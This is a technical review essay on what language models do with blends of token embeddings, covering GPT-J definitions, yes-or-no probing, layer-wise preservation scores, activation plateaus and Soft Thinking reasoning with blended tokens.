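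Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step. Suppose the probability that a definition starts with "a broadcast" falls smoothly from 90% to 10% along a segment, while the probability that it starts with "to wash" rises from 10% to 90%. With greedy decoding, the definition stays the same until the two probabilities cross, then changes abruptly. Testing more closely spaced points won't make the change gradual, because the most probable token has to change at some exact point.

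GPT-J's predictions could therefore change gradually even though its definitions switch abruptly. Zooming in shows that, for the pairs examined, no mixed definition is the most probable one for more than a tiny stretch. Measuring how abruptly the predictions change would require the probabilities themselves, or many definitions sampled at a higher temperature for each blend.

Greedy decoding may also account for some of the odd wording. In a discussion of later experiments, one reader pointed out that greedy decoding tends to build long phrases from obvious continuations. For example, after "a person who is not a member of the", "Church" is a likely next word whatever the vector was. The reader predicted that sampling at temperature one would give a more representative set of definitions.

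### Normalisation and the empty string

Several readers thought that normalisation might be producing the vague definitions. A comment on *Mapping the semantic void II* gives the most detailed account, though the commenter had not checked any of it. In this account, an early layer marks the position of the word to be defined, and a later layer uses the mark to fetch the word's meaning. If the inserted embedding is extremely long, normalisation shrinks the mark to almost nothing, so the later layer doesn't detect it.

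The account was meant for vectors up to 1,000 from the mean, hundreds of times further away than the tokens. It is less convincing for blends, because the midpoint of " radio" and " laundry" is only about 7% shorter than a token, so normalisation barely changes the relative size of anything added to it.

The loss of length can be larger in other models. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured it in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked positions. Equal blends of the mask token's embedding and an average of the four most likely tokens' embeddings were, on average, 14% shorter than the mask embedding. They also lay 60% of the way from the mask's direction to the average's direction, rather than halfway. Normalisation preserves direction, so an equal blend may still be off-centre when it reaches the layers. This happens when the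 endpoints differ in length, and GPT-J's embeddings are nearly the same length.

In a simpler experiment with nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J still produced a vague definition: "A person who is a member of a group." Normalisation of out-of-range vectors therefore can't be the only cause of such definitions. The border definitions may be GPT-J's default output when the prompt contains no usable word to define, rather than descriptions of a meaning the model assigns to the vector.

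The fallback depends on the wording of the question. *Mapping the semantic void* repeated its tests on random vectors with the prompt "According to the dictionary, … means" and a version naming the Oxford English Dictionary. Very near the mean, definitions about people and groups disappeared, and about 90% of the definitions from the first wording were "'to be' or 'to become'". Further out, the themes largely overlapped with those from the original prompt. The 45 segments were defined with only one prompt, so we don't know how far their borders would move with another.

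Later work gave the definition prompts to fifteen other open models and found many of the same themes, especially membership and non-membership of groups. This is evidence that the fallback is common among models. However, the work used random vectors and empty strings rather than blends of two tokens, so it does not show whether these models switch between words as GPT-J does.

### Does a stated definition match the model's use of the vector?

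A model can produce a fluent definition that has little to do with how it would use the same vector in another sentence. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed a way to check this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its embedding, so that using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence or a deliberately wrong answer. Then they asked the model to describe the word, replaced the word with the description in the request, and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same.

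On average over seven such words, the learned embedding moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples. Longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way, but the first synonym the model offered moved it only 25%. Results varied a good deal between words. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the embedding achieved 103% and the description 32%.

Some descriptions that looked wrong were effective. One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. How sensible a definition seems to a human reader may therefore be a poor guide to how informative it is about the model's behaviour.

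These vectors were trained for a purpose, so they don't show how well models can describe blends. But the same check would work on GPT-J's blends. If the midpoint of " Laos" and " trumpet" functions as a Laotian trumpet, replacing it with the words "Laotian trumpet" in other sentences should leave the predictions much the same. Without such a check, the evidence for even the clearest mixture is one completion of one prompt.

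Newer models also have fallback answers, similar to GPT-J's definitions about members of groups. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), asking a model to put a soft prompt into words is "surprisingly effective but not fully reliable", and the model often returns a stock instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant".

### Apples, bananas and the colour green

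Marro and colleagues avoided the problem with greedy decoding by recording next-token probabilities. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their main example was a blend of "apples" and "bananas". Llama 3 treats the blend as a fruit in every proportion, but as less and less red as the share of "bananas" grows.

The fruit question cannot show how the model interprets the blend. Both endpoints are fruits, so the answer would be yes whether the model switched from one to the other, mixed them, or treated the blend as a third fruit. The sentence "Alice bought some … at the" has the same problem. Marro and colleagues found that every blend worked as a grammatical part of it, but both endpoints are plural nouns for things that people buy.

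The question "Are they red?" is more useful, because the model answers yes for apples and no for bananas. Its answer changes smoothly between the two, which counts against an abrupt switch. But a model that mixed its responses to apples and bananas would also change gradually, so the smooth change is not evidence of an in-between concept.

When the question was about the most common colour, the answer in the middle of the segment was "green" for Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues concluded that these models "hold the knowledge that there is a fruit in between", which is neither red nor yellow.

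A simpler explanation is that green could be the second most likely colour for both fruits, since apples and unripe bananas are often green. Suppose the model predicts red 50%, green 40% and yellow 10% for apples, and yellow 50%, green 40% and red 10% for bananas. Averaging the two predictions leaves green at 40% but reduces red and yellow to 30% each, so green becomes the most likely answer. Averaging the logits instead would raise green above 40%, as in the example with red, yellow and green in the first section.

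So the green answer is evidence against a switch, which would give only red or yellow as the top answer, but it doesn't require the blend to represent a third fruit. A stronger test would compare green's probability at each blend with what the two endpoints' predictions imply, or use a pair whose in-between answer is unlikely for both endpoints. Orange might have been such an answer for apples and bananas, since it lies between red and yellow.

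Marro and colleagues also asked the models to repeat the blended word, and the only likely tokens were related to apples and bananas. No third word came up, which supports claim A with a different kind of evidence from measurements on the table. The result also weakens the case that the models treat the blend as a distinct fruit, since they might then have named another fruit, such as pears.

Two other pairs gave similar results in the models whose tokenisers allowed the comparison. The models classified every blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but their answers on whether it meows depended on the proportions. They also classified every blend of "water" and "juice" as a drink, but their answers about sugar varied with the proportions.

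The researchers also blended logical operators, such as AND with OR and AND with NAND, and described the results as "fuzzy" operators with truth values between true and false. But a 50% probability of "true" could equally reflect uncertainty about which operator the model was given. The models also often gave wrong answers for the unblended operators, which makes the blends hard to interpret.

### Two hundred questions per model

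To go beyond hand-picked examples, Marro and colleagues took 50 pairs of objects and wrote four yes-or-no questions for each pair. The questions asked about a property of both objects, a property of only the first, a property of only the second, and a property of neither. Each model answered all 200 questions at 40 steps along the segment. The researchers left out pairs whose two sentences had different numbers of tokens, because they could not match the token positions.

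| Model | Usable records | Steepest slope, average | Records outside the endpoints' range by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 5.0 | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.0% | 9.0 | 23.5% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 84.0% | 5.1 | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 5.4 | 9.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 34.0% | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 7.4 | 22.8% |
| All | 59.3% | 6.2 | 20.8% |

The slope column measures how suddenly the answer's probability changes along the segment. For each record, it is the steepest slope divided by the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. If the segment has length 1, a straight line scores 1, and a jump between two neighbouring steps scores about 40.

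The average slope of 6.2 is much steeper than a straight line, but far from a jump. An S-shaped (logistic) curve with that slope makes most of its change, from 10% to 90%, within about 18% of the segment. A model that averaged its logits perfectly would have a slope of only about 2.3 if "yes" had a probability of 99% at one endpoint and 1% at the other, with "no" taking the rest.

However, this average is not a reliable measure of how sharply answers typically change from yes to no. In half of the records, both endpoints should get the same answer, so the probabilities may hardly vary. Dividing by a very small difference can make a slight fluctuation look like a steep slope. Averages over only the records where the endpoints get different answers would be much more informative.

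### When the answer leaves the endpoints' range

The last column is better evidence on whether blends have effects of their own. Marro and colleagues checked whether the probability of "yes" or "no" at points in between fell outside the range between its values at the two endpoints. In about a fifth of usable records, it did so by at least 0.05.

The printed formula for this measure seems to contain a sign error. When a probability exceeds the higher endpoint's value, the formula adds the two numbers instead of subtracting. If that endpoint's value were 0.9, any rise above it would score more than 1.8. The reported averages are between 0.018 and 0.064, which suggests the actual calculation used a minus sign.

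Records outside the range are hard to reconcile with a switch, which only ever reproduces one endpoint's prediction, and incompatible with a plain average of the two predictions, which always lies between them. Marro and colleagues are therefore right that simple interpolation of the outputs does not explain these cases.

Averaging the logits of two endpoints can also give an answer a probability outside the range between them. Suppose both endpoints give "yes" a probability of 60%. The first gives "no" 39% and "maybe" 1%, and the second gives "no" 1% and "maybe" 39%. Averaging the logits raises "yes" to 83% because it is the only answer that both endpoints favour. Probabilities can also fall below the range if the model shifts towards words other than "yes" and "no", a possibility that the researchers mention in a footnote.

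These results therefore don't show that a blend has its own meaning. To show that, the deviations would have to be larger than averaged logits predict, and they would have to fit together across questions. If the model treated a blend of two animals as a third animal, its answers about size, diet and habitat should describe one consistent animal.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Mapping the semantic void II* describes two zones with a sharp border, where an unrelated definition sometimes appears, while Marro and colleagues describe blends as "proper concepts with well-defined properties". Much of this difference may come from how each study questioned its model. Looking only at Llama 3's most probable answer to "Are they red?" would have shown an abrupt switch from yes to no, like GPT-J's borders, instead of a gradual change.

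The choice of words matters too. A blend of apples and bananas can keep the many things they have in common, but " London" and " transistor" share little except that both are nouns. GPT-J is also older than the other six models, so the two studies differ in the model, the words and the way of reading the answer. Running the yes-or-no questions on GPT-J, or the definition prompt on apples and bananas in Llama 3, would separate these explanations.

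For now, the looser standard for claim B fits most of the results well. Blends usually keep what their endpoints share, and where the endpoints differ, the model's response changes over a limited part of the segment. The only evidence that blends have meanings their endpoints lack is a few GPT-J definitions and some out-of-range probabilities, and neither has been tested against the simpler explanations.

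The most similar later test, on 2026 models, gave a result closer to a switch from one word to another. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) blended three words with different obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, with one at 50% and the others at 25% each. When asked for the colour, the models gave the colour of the 50% word a probability of 99.5%. The blend of apples and bananas may have produced green because both fruits can be green, but blood, grass and sky have no obvious second colour in common.

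## Following a blend through the layers

A definition or a yes-or-no answer shows only the model's output. Recording the hidden states as well shows whether the proportions of a blend persist through the layers. These experiments are the main evidence on claim B, that a model doesn't treat the midpoint of two tokens as a mixture of them. Each experiment runs the model once, without feeding any output back as input.

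### A triangle of colours

Backour reported 99.5% for the majority colour in 50/25/25 blends, averaged over six sets of three words and ten wordings of the question. A model that kept the proportions would have given that colour 50%.

Backour ran 325 three-way blends through Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it to cover the whole range of proportions. If these form a triangular grid, it has 25 points on each side, and the weights change in steps of about 4 percentage points. Each corner of the triangle is one unblended word, and the colour of each point combines the model's probabilities for red, green and blue. For both models, the triangle consists of three nearly solid patches with narrow borders, rather than the smooth gradient that would appear if the model preserved the proportions.

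Unlike GPT-J's definitions, the triangles show probabilities, so greedy decoding can't be the reason for their narrow borders.

### How much of the mixture is left

Backour then looked for the point in the network where the proportions disappear. Let h(w) be the hidden state for a blend with a share w of one word and 1 − w of another, so that h(1) and h(0) belong to the unblended words. The recovered weight is

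α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The recovered weight measures how far along the line from h(0) to h(1) the blend's hidden state lies. If the layers preserve the mixture, a 30% blend has a recovered weight of 30%. If the recovered weight is only 2%, the blend has become almost indistinguishable from the second word along that line.

A preservation score summarises the errors:

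score = 1 − (average of |α(w) − w|) / Z

Backour set Z so that exact preservation scores 1 and a hard switch at the halfway point scores 0. For evenly spread weights, Z is ¼. If the recovered weight follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve centred on the halfway point, a score of 0.63 means that the weight goes from 10% to 90% within about half of the segment. At a score of 0.33 this takes about a quarter of the segment, and at 0.13 about a tenth.

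The score would also be 0 if every blend, whatever its proportions, had a recovered weight of 50%. That isn't the case in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, where Backour's plots show curves that look more and more like steps in deeper layers. The recovered weight also doesn't measure movement perpendicular to the line, so a blend could score well even if its hidden state were far from any point between the two words' hidden states.

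The test set has 1,000 items on seven properties, such as temperature, size and hardness. Each item blends two words with different answers, such as "lava" and "fridge" for hot or cold. Backour kept an item only if the trained model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50% for each unblended word. This ensures that the questions make sense. It also selects pairs with clearly different answers, so the scores may be a poor guide to blends of more closely related words, such as apples and bananas.

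### Trained models and their untrained copies

A network distorts blends even before training, because normalisation and other steps are not linear. To measure this, Backour ran the same blends through five copies of each model that had the same architecture but random weights.

| Model | Final-layer score, trained | Final-layer score, untrained (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
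| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Every trained model preserves mixtures less well than its untrained copies, and larger models do worse than smaller ones in the same family. The architecture accounts for a good part of this. In the largest Qwen model, the 27B, the untrained copies lose 0.39 of a possible 1 point, and training removes another 0.48. Training removes at least as much from the 9B model, so the further drop from 9B to 27B also appears in full in the untrained copies.

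Normalisation might explain much of the untrained copies' drop in score. If two perpendicular vectors have equal length, stretching all their blends to that length puts the 25% blend only 18% of the way along the line between them. This lowers the score to 0.83 without any learning.

The damage from training builds up over many layers. After the first layer, the trained Qwen3.5-4B scores 0.820, higher than its untrained copies at 0.696. Its score falls to 0.507 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.332 at the end, while the untrained copies stay above 0.69 throughout. Gemma-4-E4B-it declines less steadily, dropping to 0.385 at the quarter mark, rising to 0.539 halfway and ending at 0.475.

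These scores probably describe the position that holds the blend, because Backour reports a perfect score before the first layer, when no other position contains any trace of the blend. The model produces its answer at a later position, which can draw on the blend's hidden state at every layer. The final-layer score therefore measures how the network treats the blend, not the last step before the answer.

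### What a perfectly linear network would answer

Even if the hidden states preserved the mixture exactly, the model wouldn't average the two words' predictions, because of how it turns the last hidden state into probabilities.

Let z_A and z_B be the logits for the two unblended words, and q_A and q_B the resulting predictions. If the last hidden state (after the final normalisation) is an exact blend, so are the logits, since the output table only multiplies and adds:

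z = w·z_A + (1 − w)·z_B

The softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which turns sums into products and weights into powers. So the probability of a token y is

q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1 − w)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled to add up to one.

In the earlier example with red, green and yellow, the geometric mean at w = ½ raised green from 9% to 32%, slightly below the other two colours.

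Slightly different predictions put green first. If one word gives red 90%, green 9.5% and yellow 0.5%, and the other swaps the figures for red and yellow, the midpoint gives green 41% and the others 29% each, although neither word alone gives green even 10%. Green comes first because each word's favourite gets only 0.5% from the other word. An answer with probability m for both words beats their two favourites at the midpoint when m² is greater than the product of each favourite's two probabilities.

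The readout could therefore produce answers that neither endpoint favours, including the "green" that several models gave for apples and bananas. It might also contribute to GPT-J's vague definitions at the borders, if "a person who" is a moderately likely way to begin a definition of both words.

The readout also makes changes steeper when the model is more confident at the endpoints. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives a different one 99% probability at each endpoint. The shift from 10% to 90% probability then takes up 48% of the segment. If the endpoint probabilities are 99.99%, it takes up 24%.

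But this effect is too weak to explain the colour test. If each word gave its own colour a 99% probability and the other two 0.5% each, a perfectly linear network would give the majority colour 65% in a 50/25/25 blend. To reach 99.5%, each word would have to make its own colour about 25 billion times as likely as either of the others. The layers therefore almost certainly account for most of the result. The readout matters more when a model feeds its own mixtures back as input, as Backour shows, because the distortion then repeats at every step.

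### Plateaus and jumps between hidden states

Two years before Backour's tests, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found similar switches by interpolating hidden states instead of token embeddings (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). They ran two prompts through a model and took the hidden state at the last position after the first layer. Then they reran the first prompt with that hidden state replaced by a point on the segment between the two. They did this for 50 points along the segment and measured how far the final hidden state moved from its original value.

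One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed near either end of the segment and jumped in between. The flat parts are often called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas around them stable regions. When the two prompts were a sentence about a dusty book ending in "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

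They concluded that the regions seem to match differences in meaning. Their examples better fit a narrower description, that the regions match differences in the predicted next token. They count "pick up the phone to call her" and "to call him" as dissimilar, although the two mean nearly the same, and "pages of" and "pages in" as similar. The model predicts different next tokens for the dissimilar prompts, such as "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

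The straight lines for similar prompts are also weak evidence that the model mixes them. In a larger sample, the straightest lines all came from pairs of prompts that shared a last token, while the steepest jumps came from pairs with different last tokens. After only one layer, two hidden states for the same token are probably close together, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance.

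The results on size and training are more robust. Janiak and colleagues tested two OLMo and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical jump was steeper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance travelled, with no jump. The jump appeared and sharpened during training, and it kept sharpening for longer in the 7B model than in the 1B model.

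They also mapped flat slices through three hidden states of OLMo-7B, much like Backour's triangles. A slice is a smooth gradient before training and has solid patches with sharp borders by the end, after 2.75 trillion tokens. The two studies used different models, started from different layers and measured different things, so their agreement is good evidence that training really has this effect.

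Newer models have such borders too. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues moved a point along the arc between two hidden states in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed in response (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026). Between two hidden states from real text, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Artificial vectors with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them.

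The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sharp borders therefore lie between the hidden states that real text produces, rather than being spread evenly through the space.

### The Gemma exception

Janiak and colleagues mention seeing similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but give no details. This is hard to reconcile with Backour's results, in which Gemma 4 switches much as Qwen3.5 does and its 31B version has one of the lowest scores.

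Gemma 4 did not exist in 2024, so the family may have changed since then. But *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, which was already available in 2024. Marro and colleagues' results on yes-or-no questions also suggest that earlier Gemma models had plateaus, since the answers of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 changed about as steeply as those of Llama 3.

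The measurement method could be responsible. Janiak and colleagues moved in a straight line and measured the result after the last layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the hidden state, which keeps its length constant, and stopped one layer earlier because the last layer is known to behave unusually. Gemma-4-E4B-it's preservation score rises and falls across layers, which also shows that the choice of layer can matter a good deal in this family. Repeating the 2024 experiment on Gemma 2 with both methods would show whether the exception was a property of the model.

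### Evidence that outputs do add up

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about blends in *Superposed Decoding*. They wanted to write several drafts of a text at once by giving Llama-2-7B a blend of the drafts' latest tokens. This works if the output for the blend is close to the weighted average of the outputs for the separate tokens. They compared the two for blends of three tokens and found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.6 over the first ten steps, which they considered linear enough.

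A complete switch could also pass this test. Suppose the three separate outputs are perpendicular and equally long, and the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the model produced only the output for the token weighted 50%, the cosine with the weighted average would still be 0.82. The drafts also tend to contain interchangeable words, such as "struck" and "hit" in a sentence about the Titanic, which would produce similar outputs anyway. The result shows that blends of likely next words can be useful, but it doesn't count against claim B.

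### Why would training produce switches?

Backour's untrained copies show that the learned weights make blends collapse further, but they don't show which part of training is responsible. Models are trained only on real tokens, so nothing teaches them to handle the points in between. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a network with random weights hasn't been trained on blends either, and it preserves mixtures better.

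Training on real tokens also affects how a model processes the points between their embeddings, because the same weights process every vector. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) tracked this effect in three tiny models trained on an artificial language. In that language, tokens from class M always came before tokens from class N, and tokens from class P before tokens from class Q. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the 50 M tokens, did the same for the 50 P tokens, and tested points on the segment between the two averages.

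Early in training, the models predicted N near one end and Q near the other, with a smooth change in between. In the smallest model, the boundary then became sharper and stayed that way. The largest model trained for far longer on the same 8,000 sequences, and the pattern eventually disappeared. The model no longer predicted N even for the average of the M tokens, although it still usually predicted correctly for actual M tokens.

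The space between tokens therefore has a sensible structure at first and can lose it through heavy overfitting. But the overfitted model's predictions in between become meaningless rather than switching from one class to the other. The smallest model's firmer boundary is closer to what happens in large models, and the lack of blends in the training data doesn't explain it. A more direct test would be to train a language model on blends as well and then repeat Backour's measurements.

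#### Suppressing noise

Another explanation starts from the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each concept has its own direction, and since the directions can't all be perpendicular, one active concept slightly activates many others. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes how a network could calculate with concepts stored this way. Such a network must filter out these weak activations and still respond to strong ones.

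If a blend contains 20% of a second word, the layers might remove that share as noise. This explanation is less complete near the midpoint, where both words are at about half strength and a fixed threshold would let through both or neither. Losing both would fit GPT-J's vague definitions at the border, but producing one word's answer in full would also require some competition between the two.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested the basic prediction. They rotated hidden states from real text in random directions, and GPT-2's output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors instead, the output changed immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found no such plateaus around artificial hidden states built from components that a sparse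 autoencoder had identified. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting hidden states into candidate concepts.

Plateaus alone don't show that the network treats concepts differently from noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore pushed hidden states along directions for particular concepts, such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two such directions. They recorded how far each push had to go before the output changed by a set amount. Let x and y be the two components of a push, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone. The limits then follow

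x^p + y^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is above 2, a push toward a mixture of two concepts has to be larger than a push along either one to have the same effect, as one would expect if the network filters out mixtures as noise.

Across 318 pairs of concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30, against 2.02 for random directions. Five other models gave similar results. The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real concepts, which would bring the measured p closer to 2. In a toy network whose concepts they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. With moderately inaccurate directions, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

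They also accept that plateaus may have another cause. Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers behind the superposition theory, had proposed a simpler explanation in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post. A model that is usually right about real text has to give stable answers when small, irrelevant details change, so its output should vary little around real hidden states. It doesn't need the same stability around vectors that real text never produces. This explanation would hold with or without superposition.

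Heimersheim replied that this explains why we should expect plateaus but not how the model creates them. When he disturbed GPT-2's last layer instead of an early one, the difference between real and random vectors disappeared, so the conversion to probabilities was not the cause. Finlayson and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the layers' feedforward parts, which process each position separately. Neither finding shows whether the effect's purpose is to suppress noise or just to make the model reliable on ordinary text.

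#### Confident predictions

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in the text, so the model needs clearly different final hidden states for contexts that lead to different tokens. The layers may therefore learn to enlarge small differences that affect the next token and shrink those that don't.

This would explain why the jumps appear between prompts with different continuations. It would also fit Janiak and colleagues' finding that similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

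The evidence is circumstantial, because model size and training time change many things besides confidence. A controlled test would need languages in which the experimenter decides how predictable the next word is. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) provides three toy languages in which every context has exactly one correct next word, but the test would also need versions with several equally likely next words. If confidence makes the switch between blended words sharper, models trained on the original languages should switch more sharply than models trained on those versions.

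## Models that feed blends back to themselves

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, picks one and discards the rest. Some methods instead feed a blend of the likely tokens back into the model so that it might follow several lines of reasoning at once. This can only work if the blend keeps the tokens' meanings separate as it passes through the network, so these methods test claim B over long stretches of practical reasoning.

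### Soft Thinking, step by step

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed a version that needs no training. Each reasoning step goes like this:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities.
2. The program keeps only the most likely tokens (10 or 15 worked best) and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. It multiplies each token's embedding by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the soft token.
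4. The soft token goes into the next position, where a word's embedding would normally go.

When the most likely token is the marker for the end of thinking, the model switches to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. A second rule, Cold Stop, can end the reasoning earlier by inserting that marker if the entropy of the token probabilities stays low for a set number of steps. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Zhang and colleagues added Cold Stop because models are not trained on blends and tend to start repeating themselves.

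Their argument that soft tokens keep alternatives open starts from an exact formula. The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every possible next token t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Soft Thinking replaces the whole sum with a single run of the model on the blend, and repeats this at every later step. The result is exact only if the model's prediction for a blend equals the weighted average of its predictions for the endpoints. This equality is the demanding standard for claim B, and the softmax alone is enough to break it.

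The reported gains are modest. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, and correct solutions became 11.6% shorter. The largest reduction in length was 22.4%, for another model. Average gains on coding benchmarks were 0.5 to 0.9 points.

Nearly two-thirds of QwQ's improvement comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Soft Thinking solved 25 of them, compared with 24 for greedy decoding and an average of 23 for ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of settings for Cold Stop and reported the best.

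Without Cold Stop, QwQ solved only 22 of the AIME problems, and its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 62.72% to 56.98%, below the 62.00% it scored with ordinary sampling. On these two benchmarks, the advantage over ordinary reasoning depends entirely on the stopping rule. A rule that cuts off repetitive reasoning might also help a model that uses ordinary tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blends.

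### Does the model follow more than one token?

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Soft Thinking on three models and eight benchmarks. The procedure it describes has no Cold Stop. The table gives average scores in per cent, and the last column shows the scores when random noise is added to the weights of each blend.

| Model | Ordinary tokens, greedy | Ordinary tokens, sampled | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
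|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. This conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the 57.71% that Wu and colleagues got for QwQ on LiveCodeBench is close to the 56.98% that Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop.

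To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected almost a million reasoning steps from QwQ. At each step, they compared the model's predictions after the soft token, after its heaviest token alone, and after its second-heaviest token alone. The heaviest token gave nearly the same prediction as the soft token at most steps, but the second-heaviest often gave one about as different from the soft token's as possible.

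Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, made a similar comparison using hidden states. Every 50 steps, they replaced QwQ's soft token with the token that had the most weight in it. The hidden states with and without the swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so the swap barely changed them.

But the blends often had little mixture to lose. Their weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for an even blend of two tokens. A two-token blend with an entropy of 0.18 is split about 96/4. If the two tokens' hidden states were perpendicular and equally long, the hidden state of a perfectly preserved blend would still have a cosine of 0.999 with that of the heavier token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that most soft tokens were close to ordinary tokens before they entered the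 model.

The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34 nats, however, so some soft tokens must have been far more mixed than average. If a quarter of them were even blends and the rest were pure, the average entropy would be about 0.17 nats, but the same perfect network would average a cosine of only 0.93. The measured 0.996 would then be a sign of collapse, unless the candidates' hidden states were already very similar. They may well have been, because the mixed cases were mostly choices between prepositions or punctuation marks. Comparing only well-mixed soft tokens whose candidates differ in meaning would be a better test than these averages.

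Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on steps where the two likeliest tokens led to different predictions, setting the weights to 60% and 40% by hand. They read the intermediate layers with the Logit Lens, which applies the output table to a hidden state before the last layer to show the likeliest next tokens at that point. Over the first two or three layers, the blend's likeliest next tokens overlapped more and more with those of both endpoints. After that, the overlap with the heavier token rose until it was complete, while the overlap with the lighter one shrank. This is good evidence for a switch, and it fits the colour tests and preservation scores from single runs.

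Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave Pythia-1B equal-weight blends of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of the trained model's predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, while in a copy with random weights it stayed near the maximum. The drop developed gradually during training. This is weak evidence that training makes the model reduce a blend to one of its tokens. An untrained network makes nearly uniform predictions after any input, including a single token, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserved the blend. A trained model can also make low-entropy predictions about the next word without having reduced the blend to one token.

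Models can reason with soft tokens, which they weren't trained on, likely because one token usually has nearly all the weight. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) suggests instead that models can process soft tokens because these stay within the convex hull of the embeddings, but every blend lies in the hull, including bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ an unweighted average of the embeddings of the five most likely tokens at each step, it solved 2 of the 30 AIME problems, and its average output came close to the limit of 32,768 tokens.

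### Why noise helps

If the model follows the token with the most weight at each step, Soft Thinking amounts to greedy decoding with small disturbances. Wu and colleagues found that its reasoning texts overlapped more with greedy texts than sampled texts did. Greedy decoding is known to produce repetitive text, and it does much worse than sampling for two of the three models in the table. The resemblance to greedy decoding can't fully explain Soft Thinking's lower scores, though, because QwQ does slightly better with greedy decoding than with sampling and still loses two points with soft tokens.

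The noise in the table's last column comes from the Gumbel-softmax method. It adds a random number g(i) to the logarithm of each token's probability and computes new weights:

weight(i) = exp((g(i) + log p(i)) / τ) / Σ exp((g(j) + log p(j)) / τ)

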